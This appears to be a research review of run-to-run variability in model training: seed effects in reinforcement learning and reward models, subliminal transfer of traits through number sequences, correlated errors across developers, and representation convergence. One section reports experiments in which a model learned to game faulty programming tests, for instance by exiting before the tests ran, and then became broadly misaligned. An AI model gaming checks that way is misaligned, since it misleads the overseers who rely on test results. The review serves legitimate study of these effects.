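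The training procedure still affected how often each preference appeared. The tests with red and green lines gave quite different results with textured backgrounds, whose colours were unevenly spread across the channels, but much more similar results with black backgrounds.

Some preferences were very rare. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly competent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek searched 22 measurements per agent for unusual behaviour, so they were likely to find some unique agents. A researcher who trained only ten agents would probably have missed this preference.

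The maze experiments don't show that the feedback loop caused the split. Either channel was enough to solve the task, so networks trained on a fixed set of labelled images might split in the same way. To isolate the effect of self-generated data, researchers would have to compare these agents with others trained on identical recorded attempts.

### Reward models that disagree on new answers

Language models often learn from a reward model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The reward model comes from its own training run, so chance can affect the reward before RL begins.

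Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured this effect for three tasks: summarising online posts, answering users helpfully, and writing summaries that agree with their sources. They pre-trained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

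The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. To see whether they also agreed on new answers, Eisenstein and colleagues had a language model write several answers to each prompt and used one reward model to pick the best. The other reward models scored the chosen answers lower than the model that picked them did, and the gap was larger for those with a different pre-training seed from that model. This gap did not disappear in larger models.

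When two reward models with different pre-training seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time on post summaries and on helpfulness, though in some cases the two answers may have been nearly equal in quality. But RL also reduced the correlation between the reward models' rankings, because the language model had learned to score well with the particular reward model used to train it. The reduction was larger when the penalty for moving away from the original language model was weak.

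Combining the scores of several reward models, by averaging or another method, reduced this problem. This worked better when the models had different pre-training seeds than when they differed only in their fine-tuning seed. But it did not correct errors that all the reward models shared. For example, language models trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, and ones trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. These shared errors probably came from the training procedure or the data rather than the seed.

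Later work supports both points. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data, with the same frozen language model underneath, but the rewards they gave identical answers still varied substantially. The variation was not only due to some models giving higher scores overall. By contrast, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found consistent differences in values between reward models built on Meta's Llama and those built on Google's Gemma. The paper also trained its own reward models on both with the same preference data, and the differences persisted.

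Held-out accuracy is also a poor predictor of which reward model will train a language model best. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the most accurate reward model was not always the most effective, and that the best choice depended on the language model's starting weights. A reward model can rank answers correctly but give them such similar scores that the language model learns slowly.

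### Benchmark scores after reinforcement learning

Average scores usually vary little when researchers repeat RL from the same starting weights. *WinDOM* (2026) trained a model to locate items on a computer screen. The seed controlled the choice and order of the training prompts and the random sampling of the model's attempts. Over three runs, accuracy varied by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, depending on the test.

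In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) found similarly small differences between runs of a 32-billion-parameter model that learned to solve programming problems. They compared reward rules that counted different tests, with three seeds for each. When the reward counted only tests with short inputs, the model solved 61.7% of benchmark problems, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. When it counted every test, the model solved 61.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation was about 0.7 to 1.0 points. Repeating such experiments takes a lot of compute, since a full run of the larger model used 256 GPUs for about 44 hours.

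The reward rule had a clearer effect on how the larger model failed. On hard problems, the results were:

| Tests counted in the reward | Programs that exceeded time or memory limits | Programs that crashed or gave wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short inputs only | 17.3 ± 1.3% | 37.5 ± 0.7% |
| All tests | 8.7 ± 0.9% | 49.0 ± 3.3% |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over three seeds. The types of failure varied more between seeds than the overall score did, but the differences between the reward rules were larger still.

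In mathematics, *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports standard deviations of about 0.45 points for GRPO over three seeds, averaged over six benchmarks. Scores on single benchmarks vary more. Three GRPO runs in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) averaged 49.5, 50.2 and 50.2, but scored between 24.2 and 26.5 on one competition's problems.

Runs can also differ in how varied their answers are. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) measured how often three GRPO models solved competition problems in one attempt and how often at least one of 256 attempts was correct. The model that did worst with one attempt, at 7.6%, did best with 256, at 47.8%. The other two scored 8.4% and 8.7% with one attempt, and 43.3% and 44.4% with 256. This may be chance, since there were only three seeds and few problems, but it is consistent with some runs settling more firmly on a few methods.

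Little evidence suggests that RL makes average scores much less repeatable than supervised fine-tuning does. *SD-Search* (2026) claims that it generally does, but in its own test the standard deviation across five seeds per method was 0.8 points for RL and 0.7 for supervised fine-tuning.

Results on other tasks are much less repeatable. In *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), which trained agents to reason while information was still arriving, the scores from three GRPO runs had standard deviations of 6, 5 and 12 points on three tasks. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports that training runs with identical set-ups in one simulated environment "can diverge substantially".

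### Whether a model uses its reasoning

Mendi and Bent examined whether the model's written reasoning affected its decision to speak. They counted how often the decision changed when they cut the reasoning off halfway and when they replaced all of it with meaningless filler of the same length. The original model changed its decision in 27.7% of cases with half its reasoning and in 40.3% with filler. The difference, 0.126, is the dependence gap. A positive gap means the first half of the reasoning helped preserve the decision.

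They then trained the model with two rewards. One rewarded only correct decisions, and the other added a bonus when the decision depended on the reasoning. Three seeds of each gave these dependence gaps:

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| Accuracy and dependence | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

All six gaps were statistically significant when tested across conversations. That test shows that a particular trained model has a gap, but not that its reward caused the gap. Someone who trained only the second accuracy model would have concluded that the accuracy reward makes the gap negative, while someone who trained only the third would have concluded that it makes the gap positive.

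When each run is treated as one observation, the average gaps are 0.029 and 0.084. The difference is 0.056, with a standard error of about 0.054, so the experiment gives little evidence that the bonus worked.

### Misalignment from reward hacking

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used the training run as the unit of analysis to study reward hacking, which is earning reward through a loophole instead of doing the intended task. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. The model could pass the tests by, for example, making the program exit before any of them ran, and its instructions included hints about such tricks.

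Models that learned to cheat also became more misaligned in unrelated situations, similar to the emergent misalignment that fine-tuning on harmful examples can cause. Runs that never learned to cheat did not become more misaligned. Telling the model during RL that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the effect, although another team had found no measurable benefit from this method on the models it tested.

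Jose and Stastny tested whether earlier training could provide the same protection. Before RL, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model's answers then became more favourable to reward hacking, but after learning to cheat it was more misaligned than the model trained without the documents. Misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs with the documents, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without them.

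They tested this difference as follows:

1. Reduce each run to one misalignment score.
2. Calculate the difference between the averages of the two groups.
3. Divide the nine scores into groups of four and five in every possible way, and recalculate the difference each time.
4. Find the share of these divisions that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five. All four runs with the documents scored higher than all five without them, so no other division gave as large a difference, and the p-value was 1/126, or 0.008. This is the smallest p-value the test can give with groups of these sizes, so a larger gap would not have lowered it. With three runs in each group, there are only 20 divisions, and swapping the groups gives a difference of the same size, so a two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 0.1.

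The result is good evidence that the documents increased misalignment in this set-up, which used one model and one set of problems. The size of the increase is less certain, since the lowest score with the documents was only 0.01 above the highest score without them.

The documents also made the model learn to cheat faster and more reliably, and nearly every run was cheating after 10 to 15 training steps. Starting earlier did not lead to more training on cheating, because once the model cheated successfully in every attempt in a group, the advantages were close to zero and the model stopped changing. Misalignment then stayed level until the end of training.

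### Comparisons based on one run

Mendi and Bent point out that many recent studies still compare rewards using one RL run per condition. For instance, Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues (2026) used one seed for the main comparisons in *Outcome-Mass Alignment* and two for some additional ones. They report that a new way of weighting an agent's attempts raised the agent's success rate on simulated household tasks by 7.0 to 9.4 points.

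A gain of that size would be far too large to attribute to chance if the standard deviation between runs were 0.5 points, as in the programming experiment, but chance could easily produce it if the standard deviation were 12 points, as on one task in *Never Stop Thinking*. Researchers therefore can't safely assume that the variation measured on one task applies to another.

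## Passing traits between models as a test of what is specific to a run

Comparing two models by their scores or activations can miss differences that nobody thought to measure. Another approach is to train one model on the other's output. If a student model picks up a trait from teacher-generated text that has nothing to do with the trait, and only students closely related to the teacher do so, the text must contain information that depends on the teacher's particular weights.

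In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that this happens in language models and called it subliminal learning. The standard experiment, which Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) describe in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, works like this:

1. Give a model a preference, for example with a system prompt (standing instructions) that tells it to love cats. This model is the teacher.
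2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard any answer that isn't a plain list of numbers.
4. Fine-tune a student, usually a fresh copy of the original model, on the remaining lists.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

Researchers usually compare the student with a control that learned from the original model's numbers.

Students can acquire more than preferences in this way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words. A student fine-tuned on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at letter counting, while a control scored 26.6%. They also trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. The strength of this transfer varied considerably between repetitions. Three students trained on these teachers' number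 sequences answered between 15.0% and 38.8% of prompts with female names in French, and none answered in French when the name was male.

The effect can also depend on small details of the set-up. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the effect tended to weaken or disappear when the student was tested with a different system prompt from the one used in fine-tuning.

### Why a shared starting point should matter

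Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how unrelated data can transmit a trait. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) restates its core, which concerns a single training step. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small step d. Let J be the Jacobian, a table of how much each output on the transfer data changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by Jd.

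If the student takes one step of gradient descent to reduce half the squared gap, with learning rate η, its weights change by:

ηJᵀJd

To see whether this step points the same way as the teacher's, take the product of the two:

d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

A squared length is never negative, so the student can't move against the teacher's direction. If the teacher's step was a gradient step towards some trait, a small enough student step also moves towards that trait, or at least not away from it. This holds whatever the transfer data are about. The student learns nothing only if Jd is zero, meaning the teacher's change doesn't affect its outputs for those data.

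For example, suppose a model has two weights, answers every number question with w1·w2, and likes owls to degree w1. The teacher and student both start at (1, 1). Training the teacher to like owls more moves it to (1.1, 1), which changes its number answer from 1 to 1.1. The student is trained only on that answer. Raising either of its weights would bring its answer equally close to the teacher's, so one step with a learning rate of 0.5 moves it to (1.05, 1.05). Its answer now almost matches the teacher's, and its liking for owls has risen by 0.05.

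Now suppose the student starts at (−1, −1). It gives the same number answer as before, but both weights have to become more negative to raise that answer. The same training step takes them to (−1.05, −1.05). The student matches the teacher's answer just as well, but its liking for owls has fallen by 0.05.

The proof fails when the two models have different starting weights, because their Jacobians then differ. The student's step when it imitates the teacher's change is ηJ_SᵀJ_T d, where J_S and J_T are the Jacobians of the student and teacher. Its dot product with d is η(J_S d)·(J_T d), which can be positive, zero or negative. Models with different starting weights also usually give different outputs before the teacher changes, and imitating those differences moves the student in other unrelated directions. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) also relies on shared starting weights to make the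 Jacobians identical.

The theorem gives a sufficient condition for transfer, so it doesn't rule out transfer between models with different starting weights. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that it also doesn't guarantee that transfer continues over many steps. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, increasing the change in the teacher at first gives the student a clearer signal, but if the teacher changes too much, the student may recover a smaller share of the change.

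The theorem assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights. For language models, these are the pre-trained weights from which both are fine-tuned, so the theorem doesn't cover a teacher and a student from separate pre-training runs, even if those runs began with the same random weights.

### Tests between unrelated models

Early results suggested that, in practice, models had to share a base for traits to pass between them. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between models fine-tuned from the same base, but not from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

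Dubiński and colleagues got the same result for letter counting. They trained NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano on text from a Qwen teacher that could count letters well. The student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% for the original Nemotron. Training Nemotron directly on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%, so it could learn the task. When the student was also a Qwen model, the best set-up raised its score from 27.3% to 59.8%.

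*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found weak transfer between two other families. A Qwen model with a preference for cats wrote one million number sequences, and students based on Qwen and Llama were trained on them. The Llama student named cats in a few per cent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. The Qwen student named them in 57% to 80%, depending on the training settings. Each setting had only one seed, but smaller experiments with two seeds per student showed the same gap between the students. Many experiments use only about 10,000 sequences, which may be too few to detect such a weak effect.

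### Varying one shared property at a time

Qwen and Llama differ in their initial weights, data, architecture and much else, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied these properties separately. Most of their Pythia experiments used 160-million-parameter models, including several from the PolyPythias collection of repeated runs. They also used one-billion-parameter models from OLMo, another open family.

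Tang and colleagues fine-tuned teachers to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a particular animal. They then trained each student on 10,000 of a teacher's number sequences and measured the probability that the student assigned to the teacher's animal on 50 new sentences of this kind.

Transfer between different models was often weak and appeared only with some training settings, so an average over all runs could hide it. Tang and colleagues therefore counted exceedances, which are students that give the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student does for the same pair of models. For example, if the highest control probability for "dog" is 3%, a student at 4% counts as an exceedance.

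| Family | What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Same pre-trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | Initial weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia | Data order, not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | Same pre-trained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | Initial weights, not corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
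| OLMo | Corpus, not initial weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 |

To estimate how many exceedances would occur by chance, Tang and colleagues randomly reassigned the control labels 20,000 times. For Pythia models that shared neither property, 5,010 of 26,879 students were exceedances, while 95% of the random reassignments gave 586 or fewer. The counts in the other rows were also far above chance. This is strong evidence that some transfer occurs without shared initial weights. However, the median gains leave out every student that failed to beat the controls.

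Tang and colleagues compared average gains in Pythia models under matched training settings. They found a significantly larger gain with shared initial weights, but no significant difference between sharing only the data order and sharing neither property. The median gain in the table is higher with a shared data order (1.9 points) than with neither property shared (0.8 points), but the two groups contained different proportions of each animal. For dogs alone, the median gain was 3.3 points with a shared data order and 5.6 points with neither property shared.

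A Pythia model's initial random weights can therefore still affect how it responds to another model's numbers after pre-training. Seed fingerprints also survive pre-training, but transfer shows that the initial weights can influence what a model learns later.

In OLMo, sharing the corpus seemed to help at least as much as sharing the initial weights. But none of the differences among the three groups of unlike models was statistically significant, and only three pairs shared the corpus but not the initial weights. The "neither" rows also mean different things for OLMo and Pythia, because all the Pythia models in the table trained on the same corpus.

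Transfer also occurred between models of different sizes and architectures. Exceedances made up 18% of students in transfers between Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, and 14% in transfers between Pythia and OLMo models. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required long fine-tuning that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. This decline was small in OLMo students.

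### Repeating a run with the same seed

Tang and colleagues also retrained the 160-million-parameter Pythia model with its original initial weights, data order and software version. They used eight GPUs instead of the original 32, which changed the order in which the GPUs added up gradients. Preferences transferred between the original and the rerun only about as well as between models that shared initial weights but had different data orders.

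A fault in three released PolyPythias models provided another test. These models were meant to differ from the original Pythia model only in their initial weights, but Tang and colleagues found that the original initial weights had replaced the new ones by the first saved step. The main remaining difference was that the optimiser still held a gradient calculated from the discarded weights. By the end of training, the weights of these models were about as far from the original's as those of runs with a different data order, and transfer between these models and the original was much weaker than transfer within a single model. Because of the fault, Tang and colleagues had to train new models for their own comparison.

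These results resemble Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing a single bit can have nearly the same effect as changing the seed. Most of the strength of subliminal transfer in Pythia therefore depends on the exact run, and repeating the recipe with the same seed does not recover it.

### Training on the teacher's probabilities

Related models had no advantage in a different version of the experiment, in which the student continued ordinary text and the teacher supplied its full next-token probabilities at each position. Tang and colleagues removed references to animals from the text. Every Pythia student still acquired some of the teacher's preference, and students from other pre-training runs acquired as much of it as those from the teacher's own model. The preference also passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models, across sizes and families.

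However, the teacher's probabilities can reveal its preference even when the text doesn't. If the teacher gives "bear" an unusually high probability at many positions, a student can learn to do the same without seeing the word.

Tang and colleagues tested whether students were directly imitating the teacher's probabilities for animal words. They trained students on only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and excluded 43 animal-name tokens. The exclusion sharply reduced transfer within the 160-million-parameter model and almost eliminated it when that model taught the 410-million-parameter one. Much of the transfer between different models in this version of the experiment therefore seems to come from direct imitation, which doesn't require related weights.

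### What carries the preference

In the number experiments, the student gets no animal-word probabilities, so the signal must be in the numbers. The signal may just be that the teacher uses some numbers more often. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's answers, then built new lists by drawing every number independently from those frequencies. When the teacher and student came from the same model, these lists preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo.

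Transfer depends on which numbers are common, since reassigning the frequencies among numbers with the same number of digits reduced it to near the control level in five of six tests. But the comparison between artificial lists and real sequences was uneven, because the artificial lists contained about ten numbers and these Pythia teachers usually wrote only one per answer. With one number per list, the artificial data preserved only 29% of the dog preference in the final 160-million-parameter model.

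In earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling a teacher's numbers across its answers removed most of the transfer, so in those models the signal depends more on context. Other researchers traced the transfer to a small set of positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), leaving the tokens at these positions out of training mostly removes the transfer.

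*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation of how such tokens convey a preference. A steering vector is a fixed set of values added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The researchers calculated one for each trait by averaging the change in activations that the teacher's system prompt caused. Removing this vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers prevented nearly all the transfer. The students also learned a similar vector, and undoing the change along that vector removed more than half of the acquired preference.

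On this account, a vector that makes a model prefer cats also shifts its number probabilities. A student built on the same model can reproduce those shifts by learning the same vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. In another run, a preference for cats may correspond to a different vector that shifts number probabilities differently. Blank and colleagues found that a model's steering vectors usually helped it predict its own biased numbers, but OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's.

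A single vector doesn't explain everything that students learn. Dubiński and colleagues optimised a steering vector directly for letter counting and reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for their best student. On counts higher than any in the teacher's training examples, the student scored 11.1% and the vector 0%.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) also emphasises accidental connections inside the model, which would exist only in models with closely related weights. A meaningful connection might instead lead a cat-loving model to write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives, and other models could learn that association from similar text.

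To distinguish these possibilities, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. They expected noise to weaken transfer if the signal relied on meaningful associations, but transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This supports a role for accidental connections. Hadley and Gultepe also concluded that transfer requires shared initial weights, but Tang and colleagues found transfer without them.

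They also disagree with Blank and colleagues about steering vectors. They found that students of prompted teachers did not learn the expected vector. The disagreement may be partly because they calculated the vector using requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues used the preference prompt itself.

### What is necessary and what only helps

Tang and colleagues' results show that transfer with number sequences does not require models to share initial weights, data order, corpus, size or architecture. They tested simple preferences that every model could already express, in models with the same or similar tokenisers, so the results don't show that a skill such as letter counting can pass between unrelated models.

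The failure with Nemotron is compatible with their results. Even between Pythia and OLMo, 86% of students did not beat every control, so a test with only a few settings could easily miss a weak effect. A student may also learn hidden signals poorly. When Tang and colleagues paired checkpoints from different stages of pre-training, numbers from teachers at step 85,000 had more effect on later checkpoints than on the checkpoint that produced them. Hu and colleagues recovered the teacher's trait from some data sets that had failed to change the student, and some students acquired the trait when trained differently.

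A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that two models have little in common. Comparing how much several students learn from the same numbers is more informative. In 70 of 72 such comparisons among Pythia models, the student built from the same model as the teacher learned more at every stage of training.

Sharing the teacher's pre-trained weights helps a student pick up a trait far more than sharing any other property. For the dog preference in Pythia, students that started from the teacher's pre-trained weights gained on average 45.4 points more than students that shared neither initial weights nor data order with the teacher, and 37.9 points more than students that shared only the initial weights. Sharing the initial weights thus accounts for about 7.5 points, or a sixth, of the advantage, and the rest depends on what happened during the particular pre-training run.

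## Comparing models from different developers

Nobody outside a laboratory can repeat the training of a frontier model, so the remaining evidence comes from comparing released models from different developers. These models differ in both their training procedure and their run. With only one run of each procedure, a difference between two models may come from either.

Similarities between models are more informative than differences. Two independent runs are unlikely to produce the same unusual behavior by accident, so if two models share one, that suggests a common cause in the training. The main exception is when one model started from the other's weights or was trained on its outputs, because an accident of the first run can then appear in both.

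### Agreement on wrong answers

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer:

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
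|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Every pair of models on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second agreed more than random choice would predict. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. A regression on the HELM data predicted that two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree on 60.2% of shared errors. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate, the prediction rose to 73.7%, while sharing a company added only 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company added 6.6 points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6.

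Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Errors in the answer key could also make accurate models look more alike. Suppose 20 of 1,000 four-option questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and every model gives the true answer to all 20. If two weaker models both miss the same 180 other questions and choose among the wrong options at random, they agree on 80 of 200 apparent errors, or 40%. Two stronger models that both miss only 20 other questions agree on about 27 of 40, or 67%, although they are no more likely to choose the same wrong option when both are actually wrong.

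Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy in a different way. Their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA, or κ), has the same form as the Cohen's kappa that van der Wal and colleagues used for the Pythia runs: agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible. Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option if each samples its answer from its own probabilities. For questions with m options, expected agreement is:

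p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer. If both are 0.7 and there are four options, expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3, or 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.64 then gives a κ of 0.12/0.48, or 0.25.

Goel and colleagues applied this measure to 130 models, sorted into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models in its group from other developers, to reduce the effect of developers building new models from their own older ones. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which suggests that later training contributes to the trend.

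Models without a shared blind spot can still have a positive κ, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose both models always answer half the questions correctly and have a 40% chance on each of the rest, where their answers are independent. Their average accuracy is 70% and they agree 64% of the time, so κ is again 0.25. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty does not explain the trend. Their study and Kim and colleagues' study both use the Hugging Face leaderboard, so neither independently confirms the other.

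Correlated errors also limit how well one model can check another. Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, partly because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

### Separating descent from convergence

Biologists infer family trees by comparing the traits of living species. *PhyloLM* (2024) applies this idea to language models. A method of this kind can give every model the same short openings, record how often each pair of models continues them the same way, and convert the results into distances between models. An algorithm then looks for the tree whose branch lengths best match those distances.

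Suppose models A and B are two units apart, C and D are also two units apart, and every other pair is six units apart. There are three ways to split the four models into two pairs, and the distances within those pairs add up to:

- AB + CD = 4
- AC + BD = 12
- AD + BC = 12

On any exact tree, the two largest sums are equal. If B's developer then trains B on C's outputs, the distance between B and C might fall to 3, which would lower the last sum to 9. No tree would fit those distances exactly, which suggests that B resembles C for some reason other than simple branching descent. Real distances are noisy, so researchers would also need to check whether the mismatch is larger than sampling error.

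Convergence can also produce distances that fit a tree. If better training brought both A and B closer to both C and D, the four longer distances might all fall from 6 to 4. The sums would be 4, 8 and 8, which still fit a tree, but the common ancestor would wrongly appear more recent. Prompts with many equally good continuations reduce this risk, since capable models are less likely to converge on the same one. Comparing models known to be related can also show how similar such models usually are, and seed fingerprints can provide separate evidence of shared initial weights.

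Two pairs of models on the HELM leaderboard show why comparisons need to account for shared origins. A vision-language model and a text-only model from Meta gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong, which is unsurprising because Meta based one on the other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed on 99.87% of their shared errors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Both models were wrong on the same 3,100 or so questions, about 22% of the total, and gave different answers to only about four of them. Convergence between independent models is a poor explanation for such a close match, but a common origin or a mistake in collecting the answers could explain it.

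### Similar answers to open-ended prompts

Models from different developers also give similar responses to prompts that have no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended prompts to more than 70 models and analysed 25 in detail, with 50 responses per prompt from each. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the cosine similarity between embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

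For comparison, random pairs of responses from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Jiang and colleagues describe this only as a reference point for the scale, since responses to different prompts are unlikely to be alike.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a stricter baseline from pairs of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, so a score of 0.71 between two models' responses doesn't show that they share an idea.

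Some excess similarity remained. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% in one of the original tests. But that original test compared repeated answers from the same model, so it is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that different models give similar answers.

The metaphors are more direct evidence of agreement between models. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. The share was 90.2% in responses that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 other models. Jiang and colleagues had also described a second cluster of responses, about weaving, but only 3.3% of the 43 models' responses contained this idea. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

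People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models could have learned the preference from human writing. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but stopped because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. If that result holds for the prompts used here, shared human habits cannot be the whole explanation.

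The sameness also depends on the prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for startling or unusual metaphors, the share of classifiable responses that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The models could produce alternatives that they rarely produced by default.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Similar behaviour might reflect similar internal representations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They liken images and text to the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. They argue that fewer representations are adequate for a model that has to solve more tasks, and that a larger model is more likely to reach the best one. The hypothesis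 is broader than the claim that [neurons and circuits recur between seeds], because it covers models trained with different procedures and even on different kinds of data.

Huh and colleagues mainly measured similarity by comparing nearest neighbours. To compare a vision model with a language model, they used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia:

1. For each image, find the ten other images that the vision model represents most similarly.
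2. For its caption, find the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly.
3. Count how many of the same items appear in both lists, and divide by ten.
4. Average the result over all the items.

Better language models were more similar to vision models by this measure. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wider range of tasks also had more similar representations.

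In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways that model size alone can raise similarity scores. Representations with more dimensions score higher by chance on some measures, including CKA. Deeper models also offer more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match tends to be higher even between unrelated models. To correct for both, they repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which image, recalculated the best score each time, and set a threshold τ that chance scores would rarely exceed. The corrected score is (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ. A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

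After this correction, the correlation between CKA and language-model ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour similarity stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise reports a link between performance and similarity only for nearest-neighbour overlap.

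The dispute over global convergence remains open. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the maximum over many layers can itself remove the global trend. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the global and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them harder to interpret.

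Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question whether even the local agreement is detailed. Among 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, but they may be only loosely related to it because the set contains nothing closer. When they searched 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model's nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The two models agreed on broad categories but arranged the items within them differently. Agreement increased as language models improved, but levelled off among recent ones.

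Agreement between models trained on the same kind of data stayed stable in the larger searches. The strongest objection therefore applies to comparisons between image models and text models, and it doesn't show that two language models from different developers lack detailed similarities. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the hypothesis to networks that predict how an environment will change, and reports supporting evidence along with limits that depend on architecture.

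Even strong convergence would not prove that models had found the structure of reality, because they could also converge by learning from the same incomplete or biased records of the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) criticises the inference from convergence to the structure of reality.

### Shared data and shared training methods

Developers draw on overlapping web data, so their models can learn the same facts, mistakes and clichés without any contact between the companies. They may also train on text that other developers' models generated, or on public web pages that contain such text. Goel and colleagues restrict their comparison to models from different developers, but this does not remove the second effect.

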